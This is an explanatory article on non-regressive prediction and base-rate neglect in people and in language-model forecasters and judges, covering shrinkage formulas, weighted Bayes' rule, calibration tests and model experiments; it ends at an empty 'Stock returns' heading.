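# Do AI forecasters and AI judges discount extreme evidence enough, and does oversight inherit the error?

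## What is a non-regressive prediction, and how is it measured?

A regressive prediction is one the forecaster has moved from the evidence towards the average, and moved further the less reliable the evidence is. A non-regressive prediction makes too little or no allowance for noise, so it is as extreme as the evidence, or nearly as extreme. Suppose a manager sees one brilliant interview and predicts a brilliant career. Interviews are a poor guide to careers, and luck probably accounts for part of the performance, so a better prediction lies between "brilliant" and what the average hire achieves. Psychologists have documented this error in people since the 1970s. Language models now forecast events and grade work on a large scale, and the people who supervise AI systems have begun to rely on the results. It therefore matters in practice whether the models make the same error, avoid it, or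 move their predictions too far towards the average.

An AI forecaster is a language model that gives probabilities for future events, often using search tools and combining several runs. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes one design. The model rates from 0 to 10 how typical a new piece of evidence would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical it would be if the event were not. A formula then turns the two ratings into a change in the forecast. Asking the model directly how strongly the evidence favoured one side worked worse, as the answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

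An AI judge is a language model that scores, compares or flags the output of people or other models. Developers use judges to grade test answers, pick the best of several drafts and watch for misbehaviour. A judge's score is a noisy measurement, so a developer who keeps the top-scoring draft should expect that draft to be worse than its score, an effect known as the winner's curse.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on work that people cannot fully check themselves, often with help from other AI systems. In a debate, for instance, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. If an AI helper gives too much weight to striking but weak evidence, the human supervisor who relies on it may adopt the error without noticing.

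### Matching the prediction to the impression

In the classic demonstration, from *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 114 graduate students of psychology a short sketch of a fictional student, Tom W. It described him as intelligent but not creative, fond of order, a dull writer with a taste for corny puns, and not much interested in other people. A psychologist had supposedly written it during Tom's last year of high school, based on projective tests, which try to infer personality from responses to ambiguous material. The students ranked nine fields of graduate study by how likely Tom was to be in each. A second group of 65 people ranked the fields by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A third group of 69, who never saw the sketch, estimated each field's share of all graduate students, which is its base rate.

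The likelihood rankings correlated at .97 with the similarity rankings and at −.65 with the base rates. More than 95% of the psychology students thought Tom was more likely to study computer science than humanities or education, although the third group estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. A very accurate sketch could justify that judgment, but the psychology students did not think the sketch was accurate. Their median estimate was that first guesses based on projective tests would be right 23% of the time.

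In a follow-up experiment, Kahneman and Tversky varied the stated reliability of the evidence. They told one group that students guessed the right field from similar descriptions in about 55% of cases, and told another group 27%. The second group reported less confidence in its first choices (an average of .56 against .70), but its rankings were no closer to the base rates. The subjects did know the base rates. When they ranked the fields for "Don", about whom they were told nothing, their rankings had a correlation of .74 with the base rates.

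Predictions of quantities showed the same pattern. Some subjects rated how impressive a description of a college freshman was, compared with the rest of the class, and others predicted the freshman's grades from the same description. Predicting a year of grades is more uncertain than rating a description, so the predictions should have been closer to the average. But their spread was almost the same, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentile points for the ratings and 24.0 for the predictions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experienced officers on an Israeli army selection board also predicted the final grades that successful candidates would get in officer school. The officers knew that such predictions correlated with results at only .20 to .40, yet their predictions had virtually the same spread as the real grades, except that they predicted too few failures.

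In another experiment, students discounted a test score for measuring a different trait, but not for being noisy. One group predicted grade averages from a test of "mental concentration", after reading that a person's score could swing with mood and sleep. Their predictions were as spread out as those of students who worked from the actual grade percentiles. Students who worked from a test of sense of humour predicted closer to the average, though still not close enough.

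Comparing predictions with outcomes can hide the error, because people avoid the ends of almost any scale, even when they are only translating numbers from one scale to another. This habit makes predictions look regressive even when people have made no allowance for reliability. Kahneman and Tversky avoided this problem by comparing two judgements that were both subject to the habit. Noise has a similar effect. *Regressive Judgment*, an article on research into human judgement, points out that judgements that correlate imperfectly with a variable must be regressive with respect to it. Score compression, where an AI judge uses a narrower range of scores than human raters give the same items, is therefore not proof that the judge has weighed its evidence well.

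### The shrinkage formula

For a score that contains noise, the correct rule is short:

prediction = m + r(x − m)

Here m is the group's average, x is the observed score and r is the score's reliability. If a class averages 60, a student scored 80 and the test has a reliability of 0.5, the prediction is 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70. A non-regressive forecaster predicts 80. For a student who scored 40, the rule gives 50, so it raises low scores just as it lowers high ones.

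The rule goes back to Kelley, and *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory* (Brennan, 2012) explains its logic. In classical test theory, an observed score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores. It also equals the correlation between two parallel versions of the test, and the square of the correlation between observed and true scores. The rule leaves observed scores unchanged when reliability is 1 and replaces them all with the average when it is 0. If observed scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.5, then by Brennan's formulas, shrinking the scores reduces the typical error from about 7 points to 5.

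Some versions of the rule use a correlation in place of the reliability r, and confusing the two gives wrong answers. *Standard Formulation*, a teaching page on measurement, gives the correlation between a measure and the true score as the square root of the reliability, which in the example is √0.5, or about 0.71. This is the right multiplier when both variables are standardized, meaning that each is counted in its own standard deviations. The student with 80 is 2 standard deviations above the average in observed scores, so the prediction is 1.41 standard deviations above the average in true scores. True scores vary less than observed ones, with a standard deviation of about 7.1 points instead of 10, so 1.41 standard deviations is 10 points and the prediction is again 70. Multiplying the raw 20 points by 0.71 would give a prediction of about 74, which is too little shrinkage.

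The correlation is the natural choice when the evidence is an impression with no scale of its own. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) proposed a procedure for such cases, using the example of a publisher forecasting a book's sales. The publisher first picks a reference class, say novels of the same type, and finds that they sell 4,000 copies on average. The publisher's impression of the manuscript suggests 12,000. The publisher then estimates how often they could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If the answer is 80%, a rough index of the correlation is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky suggested this procedure to improve practice, and noted that nobody had evaluated it systematically.

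Such forecasts almost never predict a best-seller, and an expert might object to them for that reason. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this but argued that a fallible forecaster can identify a few exceptional cases only by wrongly calling many others exceptional.

Brennan also points out that if one student took the test many times, the raw scores would average out to that student's true score, but the shrunken scores would not. In that sense shrinkage is biased against every strong student and in favour of every weak one. But a forecaster sees the score and has to guess the true score behind it. The shrunken score is the one to use for this, because it is right on average for all the students who got a given score. Brennan's other objection is harder to answer. A student belongs to many groups, each with its own average, and so has as many shrunken scores as groups. The publisher has the same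 problem in choosing whether to compare a book with others by the same author or with others on the same topic. Every claim that a prediction is too extreme therefore assumes a reference class.

### Two weights in Bayes' rule

For yes-or-no events, Bayes' rule takes the place of the shrinkage formula. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it will not. Multiplying the prior odds (the odds before the evidence) by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

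If the base rate is 2% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 10, the new odds are 10 × 2/98, or about 0.2, a probability of about 17%. A forecaster who ignores the base rate treats the two outcomes as equally likely beforehand, gets odds of 10 to 1 and answers 91%.

People can also go wrong by degrees, and an exponent on each part of the rule captures this:

new odds = (prior odds)^d × (likelihood ratio)^c

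Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. Base-rate neglect means d is below 1, and conservatism, or giving new evidence too little weight, means c is below 1. A forecaster can make both errors at once. The table applies different weights to the same example.

| Weight on base rate (d) | Weight on evidence (c) | Answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 17% | none |
| 0 | 1 | 91% | complete base-rate neglect |
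| ½ | 1 | 59% | partial base-rate neglect |
| 1 | ½ | 6% | conservatism |
| ½ | ½ | 31% | both |

Kahneman and Tversky found a way to test d without knowing the strength of the evidence. Their subjects read descriptions of men drawn from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers and gave the probability that each man was an engineer. One group believed that the pool held 70 engineers, and the other believed that it held 30. Each description is equally strong evidence for both groups, so its strength cancels out when their odds are compared. The first group's odds should therefore be (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, times the second group's. The average answers were 55% and 50%, which Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, convert into an odds ratio of 1.2. For one description that had no information about the man's profession, the median answer was 50% in both groups. With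 no description at all, subjects correctly said 70% and 30%.

The same design suits language models, since an experimenter can change one number in the prompt and leave the rest alone. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models with an ideal observer whose log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) shift by exactly the change in the prior log-odds. Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, moved in the right direction but by only 6–51% of that amount. This comparison assumes that conditions are stable. If they are changing, it can be reasonable to give a stated base rate less than full weight.

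Taking logarithms turns the two weights into the slopes of an ordinary regression, a method that Benjamin and colleagues trace to the economist David Grether. They report a meta-analysis of experiments in which people revised their beliefs step by step. The average weight was 0.53 on the evidence and 0.88 on the prior belief, so people underused both. In experiments with a single batch of evidence, the weight on the base rate was lower, at 0.61. *Fooling Yourself* (2026) reports an experiment with a different pattern, in which subjects let their earlier beliefs fade towards 50% and overreacted to informative signals.

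An analyst who measures the weight people give to either the base rate or the evidence, and assumes the other weight is correct, can get absurd results. Benjamin and colleagues show this with an older experiment on biased coins, in which the coin came up heads in either 60% or 40% of spins. Subjects learned the prior probability of the heads-biased coin and the results of ten spins, then stated the probability that the coin was heads-biased. They underused the spins. With even prior odds and eight heads, the median answer was 80%, where Bayes' rule gives 92%. When the base rate is 67% and six or more spins are heads, an analyst who assumes that subjects weighed the spins correctly must attribute the whole shortfall to the base rate, and the estimated weight on the base rate comes out negative. A sound experiment therefore varies the base rate and the evidence separately, or holds one of them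 neutral.

### The base rate and 50%

A forecast can look cautious and still be too extreme. Suppose an event has a base rate of 3% and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2. The correct forecast is about 6%. A model's forecast of 20% is too high, even though it looks cautious because it is well below 50% and not close to 0. It would be correct only if the evidence had a likelihood ratio of about 8, four times the actual ratio.

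Regression here means moving a probability towards the base rate, while hedging means moving it towards 50%. The two agree only when the base rate is 50%, and for rare events they move the probability in opposite directions. The last row of the table shows how hedging arises when a forecaster cuts both weights by the same factor. This multiplies the log-odds of the correct answer by that factor, which moves every answer towards 50%. In the example, it raised a correct 17% to 31%.

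Benjamin and colleagues show that base-rate neglect makes beliefs move too far when news arrives but leaves them too moderate on average. In their example, 5% of people have a disease, and a test is right 90% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. After a positive result, the correct probability of disease is about 32%, but a person who ignores the base rate says 90%. After a negative result, the correct probability is below 1%, but the same person says 10%. Since 86% of results are negative, the person is too moderate in 86% of cases and much too extreme in the other 14%. Benjamin and colleagues measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0 at certainty and 0.25 at a probability of 50%. The person's uncertainty is always 0.09 on this measure, while the uncertainty of correct beliefs averages about 0.036.

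Reassuring news has even raised this person's estimate of the risk, from 5% to 10%. Similarly, when the heads-biased coin had a base rate of 90% and six of the ten spins came up heads, the median subject gave that coin a probability of 70%, although the spins should have raised it above 90%. So a forecaster whose probabilities are too close to 50% may still be neglecting base rates, and the neglect may even be the reason they are too close.

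The distinction also matters for correcting forecasts. Extremizing uses a formula to push probabilities away from 50% after the forecast is made. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a common version, which multiplies the log-odds by √3, on the theory that language models tend to hedge. The formula turns 20% into about 8%, which helps if the right answer was 6%. It also turns 80% into about 92%, which increases the error if the base rate was 60% and the evidence was weak. In that test, the formula made the forecasts slightly worse, raising the Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) from 0.152 to 0.154. Researchers also disagree about whether hedging is the usual fault. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) found that the probabilities models stated were overconfident.

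### Tests on forecasts

With a pile of past forecasts and their outcomes, the usual check is the calibration slope, the factor by which predictions must be stretched or shrunk to match what happened. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of prediction markets, obtains it by fitting a line:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the forecast

If a is zero, a slope b above 1 means that the forecasts were too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they were too extreme. Events that the forecaster put at 80% happen 89% of the time with a slope of 1.5, and 67% of the time with a slope of 0.5. The intercept a measures a general lean towards "yes" or "no". *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) separates the same two errors in people's judgements of whether a cell is a blast (an immature blood cell), calling them over- or under-extremity and over- or under-prediction.

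The slope measures distance from 50%, so on its own it can miss base-rate neglect. In the medical test example, the person who ignores the base rate says 90% when the correct answer is 32%, and 10% when it is 0.6%. In log-odds, both answers are too high by the same amount, the logarithm of 95/5. The fitted slope is therefore exactly 1, as it would be for a forecaster who is neither too bold nor too timid, and the error appears only in the intercept. When all the questions concern equally rare events, the slope alone can't show whether the forecaster used the base rate.

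Another test uses revised forecasts and checks whether the last revision predicts the forecast error (outcome minus forecast). If forecasters use news properly, the revision does not predict the error. Suppose a forecaster raises a growth forecast from 2% to 3%, and after revisions of that kind growth tends to come in at 2.5%. The error is then −0.5 for a revision of +1. A negative slope of errors on revisions, as in this example, indicates overreaction, and a positive slope indicates that the revisions were too small. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) used this method and found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news while the consensus of forecasters underreacts. Both can be true because each forecaster may overreact to news that most of the others have not seen, and the average then moves less than all the news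 together would justify. An AI forecaster that averages several runs or models may likewise differ from its parts, so it matters whether a study tested the average or the individual runs or models.

The last test compares the persistence a forecaster perceives with the true persistence. Persistence is the share of a deviation from the mean that carries over, on average, to the next period. The best forecast has the same form as the shrinkage formula, with persistence in place of reliability. If a series has a mean of 60 and a persistence of 0.5, and now stands at 80, the best forecast is 70 for the next period and 65 for the one after. A forecaster who answers 78 for the next period treats the persistence as 0.9. Experimenters who generate the series themselves know the true persistence, and they estimate the perceived persistence from the slope of a person's forecasts on the latest value.

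In *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), participants in a large randomized experiment forecast series of this stable kind. They overreacted to the most recent observation, and more so for less persistent series and more distant periods, where the correct forecast is closest to the average. The test measures the size of the overreaction but not its cause. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) covers three candidate explanations: a mistaken idea of persistence, too much confidence in one's own information, and "diagnostic expectations", a tendency to overrate outcomes that the latest news has made more representative.

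## Do language models use a base rate they are given?

When a problem states both the base rate and the strength of the evidence, Bayes' rule gives one correct answer, so errors are easy to measure. Language models from 2026 get such problems almost exactly right when they can work through the calculation. Models have done much worse when the evidence was a description of a person, or when they had to give a number without working it out. Real forecasts often have both features, so high scores on textbook problems are weak evidence of good forecasting.

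### The classic questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave 12 language models 16 questions that psychologists and economists had designed to expose errors in people. They tested three models from each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families: a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. All date from 2022 to 2024, so the results describe older models. Each model answered each question 100 times, and Bini and colleagues sorted the answers into "rational", "human-like" (the mistake most people make) and "other".

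Ten of the questions concerned beliefs, covering base rates and errors such as ignoring sample size, expecting a coin to make up for past tosses, and overconfidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight each, and Llama 3 70B to five. The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash did so on five and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. Across the four families, the newer large models gave rational answers about 41 percentage points more often than the older ones, and about 24 points more often than the smaller ones. On the other six questions, which concerned preferences such as choices between gambles, the newer and larger models were more human-like.

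Bini and colleagues tested language models on Kahneman and Tversky's problem of the engineers and lawyers. The prompt, which they print in an appendix, describes Jack, a careful and conservative father of four who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. The model reads the description twice, once with 70 engineers in a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers and once with 30, and each time gives the probability that Jack is an engineer. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave a rational answer all 100 times. Claude 3 Opus never did, although it made the usual human mistake only 10 times.

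As with the human subjects, Bayes' rule fixes only the ratio of the two odds, which should be about 5.4. A model that answered 70% and 30% would satisfy the rule while treating Jack's hobbies as no evidence. Bini and colleagues do not report which pairs of answers they counted as rational. Claude's 90 "other" answers may include some that moved in the right direction but not far enough.

The task was also easier than the original because the models saw both versions in one prompt, while Kahneman and Tversky's subjects each saw only one. The prompt told the models to treat the scenarios separately, but two identical descriptions with the numbers swapped are a strong hint that the numbers matter.

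Bini and colleagues also told the models to think like a rational investor who follows expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. This raised the share of rational answers to the belief questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points across the 12 models, which could plausibly be due to chance. A small effect is unsurprising, since the theory is mainly a rule for choosing between options and gives little guidance on revising a probability. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor had no clear effect on the belief questions.

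### A stereotype against a number

Four of the same models did far worse on a very similar problem. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, described "Jason", one of 100 successful professors, and asked the models for the probability that he taught computer science. In one version, 75 of the professors taught computer science and 25 taught humanities. The other version reversed these numbers. For any given description, the odds that Jason taught computer science should be nine times as high in the first version as in the second.

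Li and Rui used one description that pointed to neither field, one that matched the stereotype of a computer scientist, and one that matched the stereotype of a humanities scholar. The table gives the ratio of the odds for each.

| | Neutral description | Computer science stereotype | Humanities stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 1.18 | 1.02 |
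| Claude 3 Opus | 8.86 | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.36 | 2.58 | 1.28 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | 1.62 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 9 | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| People (correct ratio 5.4) | 2.25 | 2.02 | 1.99 |

Four of the six models used the base rate almost perfectly, and much better than people do, when the description was neutral, but they nearly ignored it and did worse than people when the description fit a stereotype. GPT-4o's weight on the base rate was about 0.1 for the computer science stereotype. Human results from Kahneman and Tversky's experiment and later replications imply a weight of about 0.4.

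GPT-4o gave Jason a 78% chance of being a computer scientist when the base rate was 75%, and 74% when it was 25%. These answers are inconsistent. The first implies that the description is very weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while the second implies that the same description is strong evidence, with a ratio of about 8.5. If the true ratio were 3, the correct answers would be 90% and 50%, so the first answer would be too low and the second too high. A model that judges by resemblance is therefore too extreme when the stereotype points against the base rate, but can be not extreme enough when the two agree.

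This is hard to reconcile with the perfect scores that Bini and colleagues report for GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. The models may have recognised Jack's description, which is decades old and famous, while Jason's is new. Jason's description may also be a stronger stereotype, because Li and Rui made their descriptions as stereotyped as they could. The side-by-side format and the unstated standard for "rational" could explain the rest of the difference. No experiment has separated these explanations, but the models failed the stricter test, which is the ratio of odds.

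A small change to the prompt fixed the error. When Li and Rui replaced "indicate" with "compute" in the request for a probability, the models worked through Bayes' rule step by step. Replacing "probability" with "posterior probability" also worked. The models evidently could use the base rate but didn't unless the wording called for a calculation. This is only partly reassuring for someone who relies on such a model, since people seldom word their questions that way.

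### New problems with every number stated

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from an experiment with newly written problems. For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which a test flags some cases as positive, and used 20 of them in the main experiment. Each problem stated the base rate (1%, 10% or 30%), the test's hit rate (how often it catches a real case) and its false-alarm rate. With a 90% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, the correct probabilities that a flagged case is real are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%, respectively. Someone who ignored the base rate would answer 90% every time.

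Jhang ran the problems on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Half the prompts asked for one answer, and the other half asked for five estimates with weights, which Jhang averaged. Averaging several guesses can improve human judgment, so the second format might have reduced any bias. The table shows the average distance from the correct answer, in percentage points, for problems stated in percentages.

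| Model | One answer | Five weighted estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.002 | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.003 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.022 | 0.67 |

Rounding a correct answer to two decimals would produce an error of 0.002 points. The weight on the base rate was 1.00 for all six. Stating the problem in counts out of 10,000 cases, a format that helps people, made no difference because the models' answers were already correct. The models did so well in a trial run that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for this experiment and reported only the averages.

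Asking for five estimates did not meaningfully help. Each problem had one correct answer, so there was no reason to give five different ones, and the models handled this differently. GPT-6.1 Sol put all its weight on a single value in all 240 replies, so its answers were unaffected. Claude Sonnet 5.5 spread its weight over a range, typically with a standard deviation of more than 6 points, and its measured weight on the base rate fell to 0.94. Averaging alone may explain this apparent slight base-rate neglect, because guesses around a probability of 8% have more room above than below, so their average tends to be too high.

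### Calculating and guessing

The near-perfect scores depended on the form of the problem. Jhang also wrote eight problems that embedded the same kinds of numbers in a story, and gave them to five models. Four of the models answered with their reasoning mode switched off. When asked for a single direct estimate, Gemma 4 26B missed the correct answer by an average of 11 percentage points, GPT-4o mini by 16, Nemotron 3.5 by 24 and Qwen3-8B by 26. The fifth model, gpt-oss-120b, reasoned before it answered and missed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

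Qwen3-8B was off by 0.02 points on the first set of problems and by 26 on the story problems. The comparison is imperfect because Jhang ran the two sets through different services, and the story problems often asked for answers on odd scales, such as 0 to 13. The scales are not the main cause, because Qwen3-8B's direct answers were off by 37 points on the ordinary scale of 0 to 100. A likelier reason is that the first set asked for the answer on the last line of the reply, which left room for working above it.

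A further experiment supports this. Four models, with no reasoning mode in use, answered 12 problems in several formats. Their average error was 5.1 points when they were asked for one direct estimate and 0.8 when they were asked to show the arithmetic step by step. It rose to 7.8 when they were asked for several estimates, and to 10.5 when they were asked for weights as well. Counting all the estimates equally changed the last figure by only 0.05, so the way Jhang combined them hardly mattered. The request for weights itself seems to have made the models' estimates worse.

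Labelling the steps did not help as reliably as doing the arithmetic. In the story problems, one format made the model write down a starting probability, then a shift for the evidence, then a final estimate. This cut Nemotron's error from 24 points to 17, but raised GPT-4o mini's from 16 to 25 and made the other two models without reasoning slightly worse.

These figures measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they do not show that the models neglected the base rate. On the scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B repeated one of the three percentages in the story in 14 of 32 answers. An average of absolute distances does not distinguish answers that repeat the hit rate, and so ignore the base rate, from answers that repeat the base rate and ignore the evidence.

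### Have the models seen the answers before?

Psychologists have published problems like Jack's for half a century, and models train on much of that text, so a model that answers a famous puzzle correctly may be repeating an answer from its training data. Li and Rui conjecture more broadly that training on many worked exercises teaches a model to recognise a type of problem and fill in the numbers, so that it applies Bayes' rule only when a question looks like an exercise. They also suspect that training on human preferences between pairs of answers rewards attention to striking features but not to base rates, though they tested neither idea.

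Jhang's new scenarios rule out memorized answers, but the models may still have memorized the method, since a problem that states a base rate, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate is a familiar type whatever the story. A memorized method still gives a user the right answer to such a problem. But forecasting problems don't come with those three rates laid out, so results on these tests may not carry over to forecasting.

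The famous Linda puzzle can be used to compare old and new wording. It describes Linda as a bright, outspoken woman who campaigned for social justice as a student. Many people judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bini and colleagues found that all four of their large models answered correctly 100 times out of 100.

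Jhang wrote 20 new character sketches on the same pattern and asked for each probability in a separate conversation. On average, Qwen3-8B rated the combination 13 points more likely than the less fitting statement alone, and gpt-oss-120b about 10 points. The commercial models Jhang tested from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not make this error on average. So resemblance can still mislead some models when the wording is new, and testing them on the famous version could give a false impression.

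Memory could explain the perfect scores on Linda, but so could the puzzle's format, which shows both options together, as the puzzle about Jack did in the test by Bini and colleagues. When Jhang put the statements about each new character into one prompt, the average error disappeared in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b too. Showing a model both cases together can reveal the rule that connects them, but a forecaster usually sees only one case.

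### Base rates the model must supply

Outside a test, nobody states the base rate, so the model has to recall or estimate it. Li and Rui tested this with a description of "Adam", a graduate student in one of three fields (agricultural and veterinary science, business, or computer science). They wrote the description to fit the first field, which is several times smaller than the other two. Five models rated how likely Adam was to be in each field and how similar he was to its typical student. The rank correlations between the two ratings were .87 to .94. The likelihood ratings were negatively correlated with the base rates, at −.84 to −.90.

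The negative correlations are partly due to the design, which deliberately matched the description to the smallest field. Strong evidence could also justify such ratings, but when Li and Rui asked the models how probable the description was for students inside and outside each field, the answers were nearly equal. By the models' own estimates, the description gave almost no information about a student's field, so their forecasts should have stayed close to the base rates.

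Rewording the prompt was not enough to make GPT-4o use the right base rate. Li and Rui rewrote the prompt four times, each time with more emphasis on Bayes' rule. GPT-4o mentioned the rule but kept judging by resemblance. Only the last version made it calculate, and it then used a base rate that was too high. When asked for the base rate separately, it put the smallest field's share of students at 2% to 4%, but in the calculation it used figures between 10% and 30%. With a likelihood ratio of 2, mistaking a base rate of 3% for one of 20% raises a forecast from 6% to 33%. A reader who checked only the arithmetic would miss this error, because the arithmetic is correct either way.

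Vitali and Banaji (2026) report better results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*. They told the models that a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated how likely each was to be the doctor, learned that one of the two had recently performed surgery, and estimated again. They also estimated what share of male or female doctors and nurses perform surgery. Across 840 sessions, the models' revised probabilities came close to those Bayes' rule gives from their own estimates, much as those of 294 people had in an earlier study.

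However, this is a very easy test of base rates. In at least 99% of sessions, the models said that exactly 0% of nurses perform surgery. If so, whoever performed surgery must be the doctor, and the answer is 100% whatever the base rate. The order of the questions still mattered. When Claude stated those percentages first, it answered 100% in all 210 sessions. When it stated them last, its median answer was 95%. As with the step-by-step arithmetic, the model followed the rule more closely when it had already stated the numbers.

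Vitali and Banaji also asked the models to rate the competence and morality of a hypothetical person who had reasoned in the same way. In the earlier study, people used base rates to conclude that a surgeon was more likely to be a man, then called someone else who said so unintelligent and sexist. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet condemned such a person more strongly than the human participants had. A model that uses base rates correctly may therefore still rate someone else poorly for doing so, at least when the conclusion sounds like a stereotype.

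## Do language models predict changes and effects that are too large?

In most tests so far, language models have predicted changes and effects that are too large. They tend to forecast that a series of numbers will stay further from its average than it does, and some extend exponential growth to absurd levels. However, three large models from 2023 and 2024 forecast a simple series almost correctly one period ahead. Instructions in the prompt have reduced the error only a little, but further training on correct forecasts has removed most of it in one narrow task.

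### A series that returns to its average

In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people forecast a series that follows a simple rule:

next value = average + persistence × (latest value − average) + random shock

If the persistence is 0.2 and the latest value is 10 above the average, the best forecast is 2 above the average, but a forecaster who perceives a persistence of 0.6 predicts 6 above it. The best forecast is always the average when the persistence is 0, and the latest value when the persistence is 1, because the series then has no average to return to.

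About 200 people recruited online each saw a graph of 40 past values, then made forecasts for 40 rounds, seeing one new value after each round. Each person's series had one of six levels of persistence, from 0 to 1. The average was 0 and the shocks had a standard deviation of 20.

Bini and colleagues repeated this with the six of their models that could read charts, using 100 simulated series for each level of persistence and five rounds of forecasts. Next-period forecasts from GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro implied a persistence close to the true one at every level. Forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which the paper classes as smaller models, implied too much persistence. As with people, the overestimate was largest when the true persistence was low.

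The large models also overestimated persistence when they forecast five periods ahead, but at that distance the measure can make a tiny error look large. If persistence is 0.2, a value 10 above the average should be only 0.003 above it five periods later. A forecaster who predicts 0.3 above the average is off by only about 0.3, but the implied persistence is the fifth root of 0.3/10, or about 0.5.

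In another version, Bini and colleagues gave the models the formula that generated the series, but not its actual persistence. This made the large models' forecasts for the next period worse, whereas similar information had made no difference to people. Bini and colleagues suspect that extra information can hinder a model even when it is useful.

### The same task in numbers

A test of a different model found overreaction at every level of persistence. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B the 40 past values as text and asked how much the series would change over the next one and two periods. They then regressed the forecast errors on the forecast revisions, where a negative coefficient indicates overreaction. The coefficient was −0.456 when persistence was 0 and moved steadily toward zero as persistence rose, reaching −0.260 when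 persistence was 1.

The spread of the forecasts shows the error more directly. The table gives standard deviations, which for the series and the correct forecasts are calculated from the formula. The last column is for the same model after the training described below.

| Persistence | Series | Correct forecasts | Qwen3-32B | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 18.9 | 4.0 |
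| 0.2 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 21.1 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 21.8 | 8.7 | 21.3 | 9.5 |
| 0.6 | 25.0 | 15.0 | 24.9 | 14.8 |
| 0.8 | 33.3 | 26.7 | 34.5 | 25.9 |

Qwen3-32B's forecasts varied about as much as the series itself, just as the Israeli officers' predictions varied about as much as the real grades. A forecaster who does not pull predictions toward the average would produce this pattern.

Simply repeating the latest value would give the same spread, and a coefficient that rises evenly from −0.5 at a persistence of 0 to 0 at a persistence of 1. Qwen3-32B's coefficient was close to this at low persistence, but it was still −0.260 at a persistence of 1, where repeating the latest value is correct. The model may have been following recent trends, or its forecasts may have contained random noise. Noise alone makes the coefficient negative, because a forecast that is too high by chance both raises the revision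 and lowers the error (outcome minus forecast). The coefficients may therefore overstate the overreaction, especially for persistent series.

Several differences could explain why the large models in the other experiment did better. They were different models, they saw charts instead of numbers, and they forecast the value itself instead of the change. Asking for the change may matter a lot, because a model that answers "about zero" when it is unsure is predicting that the series will stay where it is. Gao and colleagues asked for the change because people looking at a graph seem to start from the last point and judge the next movement. The two studies also measured the bias differently, and perceived persistence is less sensitive to random noise than the coefficient on revisions. Nobody has varied these features one at a time.

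### Stock returns

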